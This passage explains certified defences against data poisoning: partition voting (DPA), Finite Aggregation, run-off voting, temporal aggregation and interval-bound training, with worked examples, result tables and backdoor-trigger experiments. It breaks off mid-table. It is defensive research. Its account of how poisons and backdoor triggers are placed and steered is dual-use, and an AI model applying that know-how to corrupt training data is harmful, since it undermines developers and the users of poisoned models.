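To improve accuracy, Hong and colleagues also tried training for a few rounds on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones. They state that the certificate still holds, but the proof does not support this, because any poisons now reach the model without noise. Starting from a model pretrained on other data avoids this problem if those data are not poisoned.

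Hong and colleagues found that existing attacks failed even at sizes where the defence could certify nothing. They suggest that attackers may not yet have found the most harmful changes, or that a more careful proof could certify more.

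## How does splitting the training data and taking a vote yield a certificate?

With bagging, the number of base models that train on a given poisoned example is random, so the defender has to estimate how many votes an attacker could change. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, assigns each training example to exactly one base model. The defender can then count the votes an attacker could change, so the certificate has no chance of failure.

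### The algorithm

The defender chooses a number of partitions, S, and then takes four steps:

1. Calculate a whole number from each training example with a hash function, a fixed rule that always turns the same data into the same number.
2. Divide that number by S and use the remainder to pick the example's partition.
3. Train one base model on each partition, using nothing from the others.
4. To classify a new input, run all S base models on it and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

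For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Suppose S is 250 and an image's pixel values add up to 104,377. Dividing by 250 leaves a remainder of 127, so the image goes to partition 127. Because the sums are much larger than S, the images are spread fairly evenly across the partitions.

### Why the split must ignore the other examples

A hash that depends only on the example itself keeps every other example in its partition when an attacker inserts a new one. Dealing the examples out to the partitions in turn, in file order, would be simpler, but one image inserted at the top of the file would then push every later image into the next partition. All 250 partitions would change, and all 250 votes might change with them. Sorting the images first would not help, because the new image would still shift every image after it in the sorted order.

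*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this condition more generally: an item's partition may depend on trusted data, but not on any other item that the attacker might poison. The paper considers graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them, and an attacker who can add or remove links but cannot change the nodes' descriptions. The defender can therefore hash each link using the descriptions of the two nodes it joins.

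The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash, because its proof already allows for the worst case, in which every poison lands in a different partition. An attacker who knows the hash may still try to steer poisons into chosen partitions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a version that makes this harder by multiplying each pixel by a random weight before summing them.

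Training must also be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same base model. Neural network training normally starts from random parameters, and its result depends on the order of the examples, so an attacker could change the vote of a model whose partition contains no poison, for instance by reordering the file. Levine and Feizi prevent this by sorting the examples within each partition and fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They give each partition a different seed because models trained with the same seed tend to make the same mistakes. In one test on MNIST, separate seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.6% to 93.9%.

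Information can leak between partitions through preprocessing. The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled all images with constants calculated from the whole training set. A single poisoned image would have slightly changed those constants, and therefore every base model, so Levine and Feizi calculated the constants separately for each partition.

### The proof

Inserting or deleting one example changes one partition and therefore at most one base model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two votes. After r insertions or deletions, the lead has shrunk by at most 2r votes.

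Write N₁ for the winner's votes and N₂ for a rival's. The prediction is safe from that rival up to a radius of

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it loses them, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The defender calculates this number for every rival label and takes the smallest.

Suppose S is 250, the winner has 150 votes, the runner-up has 60 and the other labels share the remaining 40. After 45 poisons the score could be 105 to 105. If the winner's label comes first in the list, it still wins, so the radius is 45. If the runner-up's label comes first, the runner-up would win that tie, so the radius is 44. After 44 poisons the score could be 106 to 104, and the winner would still win.

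The proof also works when the defender has only the poisoned data. The number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one training set into another is the same in both directions, so the defender can count the votes of models trained on the poisoned data. If the radius is 45 and the attacker made no more than 45 changes, models trained on the clean data would have voted for the same label.

Separate partitions give a guarantee that holds with certainty, and the winning class needs only a slightly larger lead than under random sampling. Levine and Feizi considered 200 flipped labels in a training set of 60,000, with 50 labels for each base model. If every model drew its 50 labels at random, 15.4% of the models would receive at least one flipped label. With 1,200 separate partitions, at most 16.7% would. The winner therefore needs a lead of 33.3% of the votes instead of 30.8%, but does not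 need the further margin that random sampling requires to allow for sampling error.

The certificate also covers test images that carry a backdoor trigger. Like RAB's certificate, it does not rule out that the trigger might also fool models trained on clean data, for example by hiding part of a road sign. Wang and Feizi therefore count backdoor attacks as covered only if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

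### Replacements and the limit of S/2

A replaced image can affect two partitions, so a radius of 45 covers 22 replacements. Flipping a label affects only one partition, because the sum of an image's pixels determines its partition and does not depend on the label. The vote of 150 to 60 is therefore safe against 45 flipped labels.

The radius can never exceed S/2, half the number of partitions, because an attacker who reaches more than half of the partitions might control more than half of the votes, however good the base models are. With 250 partitions, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 125. Certifying predictions against 500 poisons therefore requires at least 1,000 partitions, and with 1,000, each base model learns from only a thousandth of the data.

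In practice, an attacker may need several poisons to change one vote. Wang and Feizi tested a backdoor attack with 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against a vote of 16 models, whose largest possible radius is 8.

### The trade between radius and accuracy

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results from 2020 for insertions and deletions. The traffic signs come from a German collection with 43 kinds of sign. Researchers have since improved on these radii. For instance, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several base models.

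| Dataset | S | Examples per partition | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
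| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The radius is roughly half of S multiplied by the winner's lead as a share of the votes. Increasing S reduces that lead, because models that learn from less data agree less often. On MNIST, increasing S by a factor of 2.5, from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions, reduced the lead at the median radius from about 75% of the votes to 34%. As a result, the median radius grew by only 14%, and accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points.

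The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of partitions S from 50 to 250 cut the lead from about 36% to 4%, so the median radius fell from 9 to 5. The ensemble also lost 14.5 points of accuracy.

The median makes this look slightly worse than it was. The ensemble with 250 partitions classified only 55.7% of the test images correctly, so about nine in ten of those had to reach a given radius for half of all test images to reach it. Images on which the base models agree strongly can gain from more partitions. The largest possible radius rises from 25 with S = 50 to 125 with S = 250, and the full curves show that ensembles with more partitions tend to reach larger radii.

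A defender can find a reasonable S without training many ensembles. Wang and Feizi found that a vote is seldom accurate unless its base models are fairly accurate, so they suggest training single models on small fractions of the data to see how small the fraction can get before accuracy becomes unacceptable.

### Why CIFAR-10 suffers most

In two rows of the table, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each base model was trained on 50 images. The MNIST models were right 77% of the time and the CIFAR-10 models 23%. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would give 10%. A model can learn a good deal from five examples of each digit because handwritten digits vary little, but five are far too few for photographs of birds or trucks, which differ in angle, colour and background.

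The CIFAR-10 models also gain less from voting. With 3,000 partitions, a single MNIST model was right only half the time, but the vote was right 93.4% of the time because the mistakes were spread over nine wrong labels. The base models for CIFAR-10 with S = 50 were more accurate, at 56.4%, but their vote reached only 70.2%. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right almost every time, so the models must have been getting the same images wrong in the same way, even though they shared no training images.

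The traffic sign models did well with 50 partitions, where the median radius of 20 was close to the maximum of 25, but much worse with 100. One reason is that the photographs range from dark to overexposed, and a model trained on only nine pictures of each sign may have no poorly lit examples of some signs. When Levine and Feizi evened out the contrast before training, accuracy with 50 partitions rose from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median radius from 20 to 23. The gains were larger with 100 partitions.

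Some datasets are too small to split. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven subject classes. With 80 partitions, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%. With 281, each base model had an average of four labelled papers, fewer than the number of classes. When they split the links between papers into more than about 50 partitions, hardly any papers in a partition were still connected, so the models did no better than one that ignores links. An attacker who can only change links cannot affect such a model anyway. To address these problems, Gosch and colleagues let each base model add labels and links that it predicts from its own partition.

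Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that the link between data needs and robustness applies to every defence. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs c clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than n/c poisoned examples in a training set of n, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, once n/c examples are poisoned, a random selection of c examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer count on enough clean data. They proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which every class follows a bell curve of the same shape, but not in general.

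If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its base models learn as efficiently as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base models with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 the new models matched the old ones with half as much data, so the training set could be split into twice as many partitions. This roughly doubled the number of poisons tolerated at a similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs the number more than tripled. These are large gains from a small change in training, but doubling a radius of 9 still gives only about 18 poisons in a training set of 50,000.

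### When the attacker can only flip labels

Levine and Feizi's defence against label flips, Semi-Supervised DPA, gives each base model the whole training set without labels, plus the labels from its own partition. A flipped label still affects only one base model, so the proof and the formula stay the same, except that r now counts flipped labels.

Because the inputs are fixed, the defender can sort them and deal them out in turn. This would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images. Dealing them out makes the partitions equal in size, whereas hashing makes some larger than others. A model with too few examples usually loses more accuracy than a model with extra examples gains. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, dealing out the images instead of hashing them raised the median radius from 606 flips to 645.

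Training S models on the full set of images would be slow, so Levine and Feizi first trained one network on all the images, without labels, for the base models to share. For MNIST, it learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. Each base model then used the labels in its partition only to learn which descriptions belong to which class.

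| Dataset | S | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off almost disappears. A base model with 50 labelled images is now right 75.8% of the time, up from 23.2%. Going from 50 to 1,000 partitions lowers accuracy by less than two points and raises the median radius from 25 to 392. With 50 and 250 partitions the median radius is at or just below the limit of S/2, so only the number of partitions limited it. MNIST gains much less because its base models could already learn from a few images.

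Label smoothing's median radius was much smaller, at 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and under 200 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 comparison is reasonably fair, because Rosenfeld and colleagues also used SimCLR. On MNIST they reduced each image to 30 numbers with a simple statistical method, and their classifier was right less than 60% of the time even without an attack. Part of the difference on MNIST comes from better image descriptions rather than from the voting.

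Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case on MNIST-1-7, with one label in each of 13,007 partitions. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, and gave each base model a single labelled image. If a test image fell in the same cluster as that image, the model gave it the same label, and otherwise the other label. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, and every prediction was safe against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all training labels. The labels are needed only to decide which cluster is the ones and which is the sevens, and about 96% of them agree. Few tasks separate into clusters this neatly, and the method relies completely on the images being genuine, since a doctored image could influence every base model at once.

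### Whether a defender needs so many partitions

DPA needs a large S because its proof assumes that a single poison can change a base model's vote. A defender who can work out how many label flips it takes to change each vote may need far fewer models. For example, suppose ten base models vote unanimously, changing each model's vote takes 50 flips, and the winner's label wins ties. The standard formula gives a radius of 5. But the attacker has to change six votes, which takes 300 flips, so the true radius is 299.

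Mohgaonkar and colleagues turned this into a method called EnsembleCert. For every base model and every label, it takes the smallest number of flips that would make the model vote for that label, then finds the combination of changed votes that would alter the result with the fewest flips in total. On CIFAR-10, this analysis gave ten partitions a median radius up to 26.5% larger than that of 1,000 partitions. The base models were infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation for which the researchers could calculate the number of flips exactly.

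## How far can voting defences be improved, and what do they cost?

The DPA certificate is pessimistic in several ways. It assumes that every poisoned sample reaches a model that voted for the winning label, it uses only each model's top choice, and it assumes that the attacker has a fresh budget for every test input. Researchers have since addressed these problems one by one. Most of the gains are a few percentage points, and some require many more models.

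### Reusing each piece of data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* introduced Finite Aggregation in 2022. The method cuts the training set into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several base models. Suppose a defender would otherwise split the data into three partitions and train one model on each. With a reuse factor of three, the defender cuts the data into nine pieces and trains nine models on three pieces each. Each model still trains on a third of the data, and one poisoned example still reaches a third of the models.

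The improvement comes from keeping track of which models share a piece. Arrange the nine models in a circle, and give piece 1 to models 1, 2 and 3, piece 2 to models 2, 3 and 4, and so on, up to piece 9, which goes to models 9, 1 and 2. (The researchers used a fixed pseudo-random pattern instead of neighbours.) Suppose the models vote like this on a photograph of a cat:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
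|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | deer | cat | cat | bird |

"Cat" has six votes, and "dog", "deer" and "bird" have one each. No piece goes to three models that all voted for "cat", so a single poison can change at most two "cat" votes. The worst poison turns two "cat" votes and the "deer" or "bird" vote into votes for "dog", which gives a tie at four each. If "cat" comes first in the tie-breaking list, it still wins, and the certified radius is 1. The radius would be 0 if a single poison could turn any three "cat" votes into "dog" votes, because "dog" would then win by four to three.

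For larger ensembles, the defender calculates how much a poison in each piece of the training data could reduce the winner's lead over a rival. Each model trained on that piece adds two votes to the piece's total if it voted for the winner, zero if it voted for the rival, and one otherwise. The prediction is safe against r poisons if the lead is at least the sum of the r largest totals, or at least one vote more than that sum if the rival wins ties.

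On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and a reuse factor of 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3% at ten poisons, but only from 19.4% to 19.9% at 20. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same, since each model had as much data as before.

Finite Aggregation takes longer to train because it uses more models. A reuse factor of 32 raises the number from 50 to 1,600. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) compared training times on CIFAR-10 with S = 250. Plain partitions took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, and Finite Aggregation with a reuse factor of 16 took about 47.

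If the reuse factor grew without limit, each model would train on a random sample that includes each example with probability 1/S, which is a form of bagging. The usual certificate for bagging uses only the vote shares. Finite Aggregation also uses information about which votes depend on which pieces of data, with a finite number of models and no chance of error.

### A second round of voting

Rezaei and colleagues found a way to improve the certificate without training more models. A neural network scores every label and votes for the one with the highest score. In an ordinary vote, a model that votes for "deer" doesn't affect whether "cat" beats "dog", even though its scores indicate which of the two is more likely.

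Run-Off Election uses those scores in a second round. The first round is an ordinary vote, which selects the two most popular labels. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. Take seven models:

| Number of models | First choice | Choice between cat and dog |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog |
| 1 | deer | cat |
| 1 | bird | cat |

With plain partitions, "cat" leads by three votes to two, and one poisoned sample can change the result. In the run-off, "cat" leads by five votes to two, and one poisoned sample can at most narrow the lead to four to three.

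The attacker could also try to push "cat" out of the first round, but two other labels would have to overtake it, which takes two poisons if "cat" wins ties. Or the attacker could try to replace "dog" in the run-off with a stronger opponent. One poison could put "deer" there by changing a "dog" vote, but "cat" would still win by five to two if, before the attack, every model except the one that voted for "deer" scored "cat" higher than "deer". The certified radius is therefore 1, up from 0.

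For a real ensemble, the defender has to check these options for every label. The hardest part is working out how many poisons it takes for two labels to overtake the winner, since the attacker can divide the poisons between them in many ways. Rezaei and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller cases.

The run-off helps most when the poisoning budget is large. With 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at 40 poisons from 19.0% to 23.2%. With 1,200 partitions on MNIST, it raised certified accuracy at 500 poisons from 32.4% to 37.2%. With small budgets, it occasionally did slightly worse than the ordinary vote, because it counts votes from models whose top-ranked class is neither finalist, and these models may be unreliable on that input.

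### The best results on CIFAR-10

Another improvement is to train several models on each partition with different random seeds and average their scores, as an anonymous reviewer suggested to Rezaei and colleagues. Each partition still has one vote, so the proof does not change, but the vote depends less on randomness in training. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, where r is the number of insertions and deletions.

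| Method | Models trained | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain partitions | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Plain partitions with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| 16 averaged models per partition, with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
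| 32 averaged models per partition, with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

With 15 or more poisons, the run-off alone matched or beat Finite Aggregation using 1/32 of the training. The last row is much better than the others. It implies a median radius of at least 18, close to the maximum of 25 for 50 partitions, whereas Levine and Feizi's original ensemble had a median of 9.

The result in the last row needs independent replication, however. Going from 16 to 32 models per partition raised certified accuracy at 20 poisons by 20 percentage points, although the gains from averaging should shrink as models are added. On traffic signs, the same change made a difference of less than half a point. The run-off doesn't explain the jump, because it added less than one point to the 32-model version. If the result doesn't replicate, the best certified accuracy at ten poisons is about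 53%.

These figures date from 2023, but in 2026 Mohgaonkar and colleagues still listed Run-Off Election among the state-of-the-art certified defences against general poisoning. Levine and Feizi's 392 is still the highest median against label flips alone.

### Counting the damage from a single attack

A defender can also drop the assumption that the attacker gets a fresh budget for every test image.

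Suppose there are six partitions and two test images. On the first image, models 1 and 2 choose the right label, and the other four each choose a different wrong one. On the second, models 5 and 6 are right, and the other four again each choose a different wrong label. If the right label wins ties, a poison can change the first prediction only through partition 1 or 2, and the second only through partition 5 or 6. Neither prediction can be certified on its own against one poison, so pointwise certified accuracy is zero. But one poison affects only one partition, so it cannot change both predictions, and at least one of them stays correct.

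Chen and colleagues call this second kind of guarantee a collective certificate. They calculate it with an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables may not exceed r. They assume the attacker fully controls every base model trained on a changed example. The programme searches for the choice of examples that changes the most predictions at once.

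Solving such a programme exactly can take exponentially long. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test images into small groups, solve a separate programme for each and add up the damage. The total may overstate what an attacker can do, because the calculation allows different poisons for each group, but the guarantee remains valid. With one image per group, the guarantee is the same as the pointwise one.

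For a single poison, the defender can try each partition in turn. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* did this for plain partitions on CIFAR-10 with S = 50, which raised the share of images that provably stay correct from 67.9% to 68.8%. Accuracy without an attack was 70.2%, so the collective count achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. This is impractical for ten poisons because there are about ten billion ways to choose ten partitions out of 50. Like other distributional guarantees, a collective certificate doesn't identify which images stay correct.

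Chen and colleagues' other proposal, hash bagging, corrects a weakness of ordinary bagging. If a defender draws 150 random subsamples of 1,000 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, each image appears in three subsamples on average, but by chance a few appear in about a dozen. An attacker who knows the draws would poison those images first.

Hash bagging limits how many models each image can influence. One hash function divides the 50,000 images into 50 sets of about 1,000. To get 150 models, the defender repeats this with two more hash functions that divide the images differently, so every image appears in exactly three training sets. With only one hash function, hash bagging is the same as plain partitioning. Using more lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their training sets independently, which plain partitioning does not allow.

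### A possible upper limit

If true, the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues limits all such improvements. Under the conjecture, no defence tolerates more than about n/c poisons, where n is the number of training examples and c is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets a given test input right with a fixed probability, such as 80%. An attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data could then reduce the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times n/c examples.

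For example, suppose there are 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal. The defender can already sort them perfectly into ten equal groups, but needs labels to learn which name belongs to which group. Ten random photographs have a 65% chance of including at least one from a given group, so c is around ten and n/c is around 1,000. An attacker who swaps the labels of two groups has to relabel 2,000 photographs. The poisoned data then look exactly like clean data from a world in which the two names are reversed, so no learner can detect the swap.

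In a harder task, the training set again has 10,000 examples, but they are copies of 1,000 inputs whose labels are unrelated to one another. The learner can only memorise the labels, so c is around 1,000. Each input appears about ten times, and relabelling those copies is enough to change the learner's answer for that input. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for both kinds of task.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible worlds require different answers for the same input. Let δ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. (This δ is unrelated to the δ in differential privacy.) A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to tell the two worlds apart. An attacker can make data from one world look like data from the other by changing, on average, a fraction δ of the examples.

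This argument shows that 1/δ examples are necessary, but not that they are enough. The proof for classes that follow bell curves has the same gap, which matters when the data are noisy. Suppose 51% of the labels for an input are right and 49% are wrong. A learner needs about 2,500 labels to identify the majority with a probability of 84%, so n/c is 400 for a million labels. But in a simple count of the million labels, the right answer leads by about 20,000, and an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 labels to erase that lead. The ratio of 10,000 to 400 grows as the labels get noisier, so no single constant can make the conjecture true for every task.

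Where the conjecture does hold, partition voting comes close to the limit. This is because, with n/c partitions, each base model gets c examples, which is enough to give the right label a clear lead. If that lead is 40% of the votes, the radius is about 20% of n/c. For 50,000 images and c = 1,000, that means 50 partitions and a radius of about 10, while the conjectured limit is some constant times 50. Because the conjecture leaves the constant open, gains like those in the CIFAR-10 table are still possible.

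It also implies that a defence much stronger than partition voting must contain a more efficient learner. Wang and colleagues tested this on a defence by Jia and others that labels an image by its nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour defence tolerated many more poisons than DPA if the defender accepted low accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA base models that measured similarity in the same way, it became about as robust as the defence by Jia and others.

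Suya and colleagues point out that the conjecture concerns one input at a time and overestimates how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy. Different inputs may require different poisons, and an attacker may be unable to insert enough for all of them.

The limit can be severe for tasks with little data. Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten partitions when they allowed attackers to poison both the labels and the links in a network of research papers. Their additions raised accuracy without an attack by 15 to 20 percentage points, but the ensemble could certify hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

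### Tests on a million images

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The times in the table are for one graphics processor, and the last column shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Partitions | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible radius |
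|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 7 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 4 |
| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

Using even three partitions lowers accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. With 16, the vote is right less than a fifth of the time and is protected against at most eight poisoned images in 1.28 million. Each base model then trains on only about 80 images per class, and many of the classes are hard to tell apart. The loss is smaller if the right label only has to be among the system's 100 best guesses, in which case 16 partitions reduce accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%.

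Computing time is less of a problem. Training 16 models took just over half as long as training one, because Wang and Feizi also made the models smaller. The computation needed to run a network grows roughly with the square of its layers' width, so they divided the width by √S. In theory, running S narrow models then takes as much computation as running one wide model. In practice, classification with 16 models took almost six times as long as with one. Some of the computation grows only in proportion to the width, especially in the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes.

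The vote often gives some protection beyond its certificate, but the amount depends on the attack. Wang and Feizi put a black square of 16 by 16 pixels on some training images as a backdoor trigger. With 384 poisoned images, the attack worked 98% of the time against a single model and 97% against a vote over 16 partitions. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, it worked 67% of the time against a single model and 0.4% against 16 partitions. Each partition had only about 80 of the poisoned images, which seems to be too few for a model to learn such a faint trigger.

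### Limiting when an attack happens

A limit on the number of poisons may be unrealistic for web data, since an attacker with automated tools can post thousands as easily as ten. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting the attack in time instead. It limits the attack's earliness, which is the time from the first poison to the end of data collection, and its duration, which is the time from the first poison to the last. Within those limits, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples.

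Temporal aggregation trains a new base model every month, using only recent data, and takes a vote among the latest models. Suppose each model uses one month of data and the latest 24 models vote. If an attack began no more than six months ago, it can have affected only the last six models. The defender assumes that all six vote for the rival class. If the other 18 voted 13 to 5 for the predicted class, that class still wins by 13 to 11.

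To certify against an attack lasting at most six months, the defender has to check every run of six consecutive models, since the attack may have happened at any time. If each model trained on three months of data, a six-month attack could affect eight models, so training on longer periods weakens this certificate.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting about 192,000 *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 news categories. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly. A sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe against attacks that began as much as eight to eleven months earlier, or that lasted as long as six to nine months.

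News changes quickly, which limits how much old data can help. Training a classifier on the latest twelve months of data instead of only the latest month lowered its accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, but raised its accuracy on travel from 52% to 62%.

A company that already updates its model every month needs little extra training for temporal aggregation, because it keeps the old models and trains only the new one. Running 24 models can also take little computation if they share most of their network. In the main experiment, all of them used the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, and each added only a small classifier. The certificate therefore assumes that nobody poisoned RoBERTa's training data, since a flaw there could affect every vote.

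The proof also depends on reliable dates. An attacker who owns a website can put a false publication date on a page, so a defender who collects web data would do better to record when the collection software first found each page. Even then, a patient attacker remains a problem. If material from Poison Fountain has been entering a dataset since the project's launch in January 2026, the attack will have an earliness of twelve months by December, more than the eight to eleven months in the headline experiment.

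## Can a single model trained in the ordinary way be certified?

Voting defences require the defender to train many models and run all of them on every input. The alternative is to train one model and work out which other models the same training could have produced if an attacker had corrupted up to r examples. If all of those models give an input the same label, no attack that corrupts up to r examples can change that label.

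There are too many possible poisoned training sets to train on each one, so researchers calculate a region that contains every model the attacker could produce. A guarantee that holds across the whole region therefore holds for all of those models, but it is usually pessimistic because the region also contains models that no attack could produce.

### An interval for every weight

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method called Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), and Sosnin and colleagues extended it in November 2025. AGT keeps an interval for every weight in the network. The intervals start with zero width, because the defender knows the starting weights. Each training step then has three parts:

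1. For every example in the batch, AGT passes the intervals forward through the network and back again, which gives the lowest and highest possible gradient for each weight.
2. For each weight, it allows for the r examples that could do the most damage and calculates the lowest and highest possible average gradient.
3. It subtracts the highest average gradient, times the learning rate, from the lower end of the weight's interval, and the lowest from the upper end.

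After training, AGT runs a test input through the network with intervals in place of weights. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

The second part depends on the threat model. If the attacker can make only small changes, AGT recalculates each example's gradients with those changes allowed and adds the r largest increases. If the attacker can insert anything, one example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the learner has to clip gradients, much as differentially private learners do. AGT then replaces the r most helpful gradients with r of the worst permitted ones.

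The proof assumes the attacker cannot affect the starting weights, the training settings or the order of the examples. A replacement therefore has to take the same place in the same batch as the original. An inserted example that pushes all later ones into different batches is outside the threat model. AGT calculates its intervals around the defender's training set, and whether that set may already be poisoned is a separate question.

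### One weight, step by step

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction for every input. The loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. The four training examples have labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every batch contains all of them. The learning rate is 0.4, the learner clips gradients to between −5 and 5, and the attacker may replace one example.

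Training starts at θ = 0, where the gradients are −1, −2, −3 and −4. Their average is −2.5, so without an attack the weight moves to 1. The attacker can keep the weight low by replacing the example whose gradient is −4 with one whose gradient is 5. The average becomes (−1 − 2 − 3 + 5)/4 = −0.25, and the weight moves only to 0.1. The attacker can push the weight up to 1.4 by instead replacing the example whose gradient is −1 with one whose gradient is −5. The interval after one step is therefore 0.1 to 1.4, and the attacker can reach both ends.

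In the second step, AGT has to allow for every weight in that interval. The gradients are highest at θ = 1.4, where they are 0.4, −0.6, −1.6 and −2.6. If the attacker replaces the last one with 5, the average is 0.8, so AGT lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.22. But this bound combines a weight of 0.1 with gradients that occur only at a weight of 1.4. The lowest weight the attacker can actually reach after two steps is 0.17.

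| Steps | Weight without an attack | Range the attacker can reach | AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 to 1.40 | 0.10 to 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.17 to 2.38 | −0.22 to 2.77 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.28 to 3.88 | −3.80 to 7.83 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 0.32 to 4.53 | −13.78 to 17.83 |

The true range settles at a width of about 4.3, because the three clean examples pull an extreme weight back towards their labels. The interval calculation does not account for this pull, so its range keeps widening, eventually by 4 per step. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths, so the bounds can only grow during training and may diverge.

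AGT's bounds for larger models are also imprecise for other reasons. AGT picks the r worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set of r for all of them. It also allows r poisoned examples in every batch, because it does not track how many the attacker has already used. In deep networks the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, and they are especially loose for the loss that developers normally use with more than two classes.

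### What interval bounds have certified

Because of this growth, AGT often needs larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. The MNIST test used only three training steps, each on all 60,000 images. The table shows the main poisoning experiments. In the last two, the earlier layers were pretrained on data assumed to be clean.

| Task | What the certificate covers | Batch size | Result |
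|---|---|---|---|
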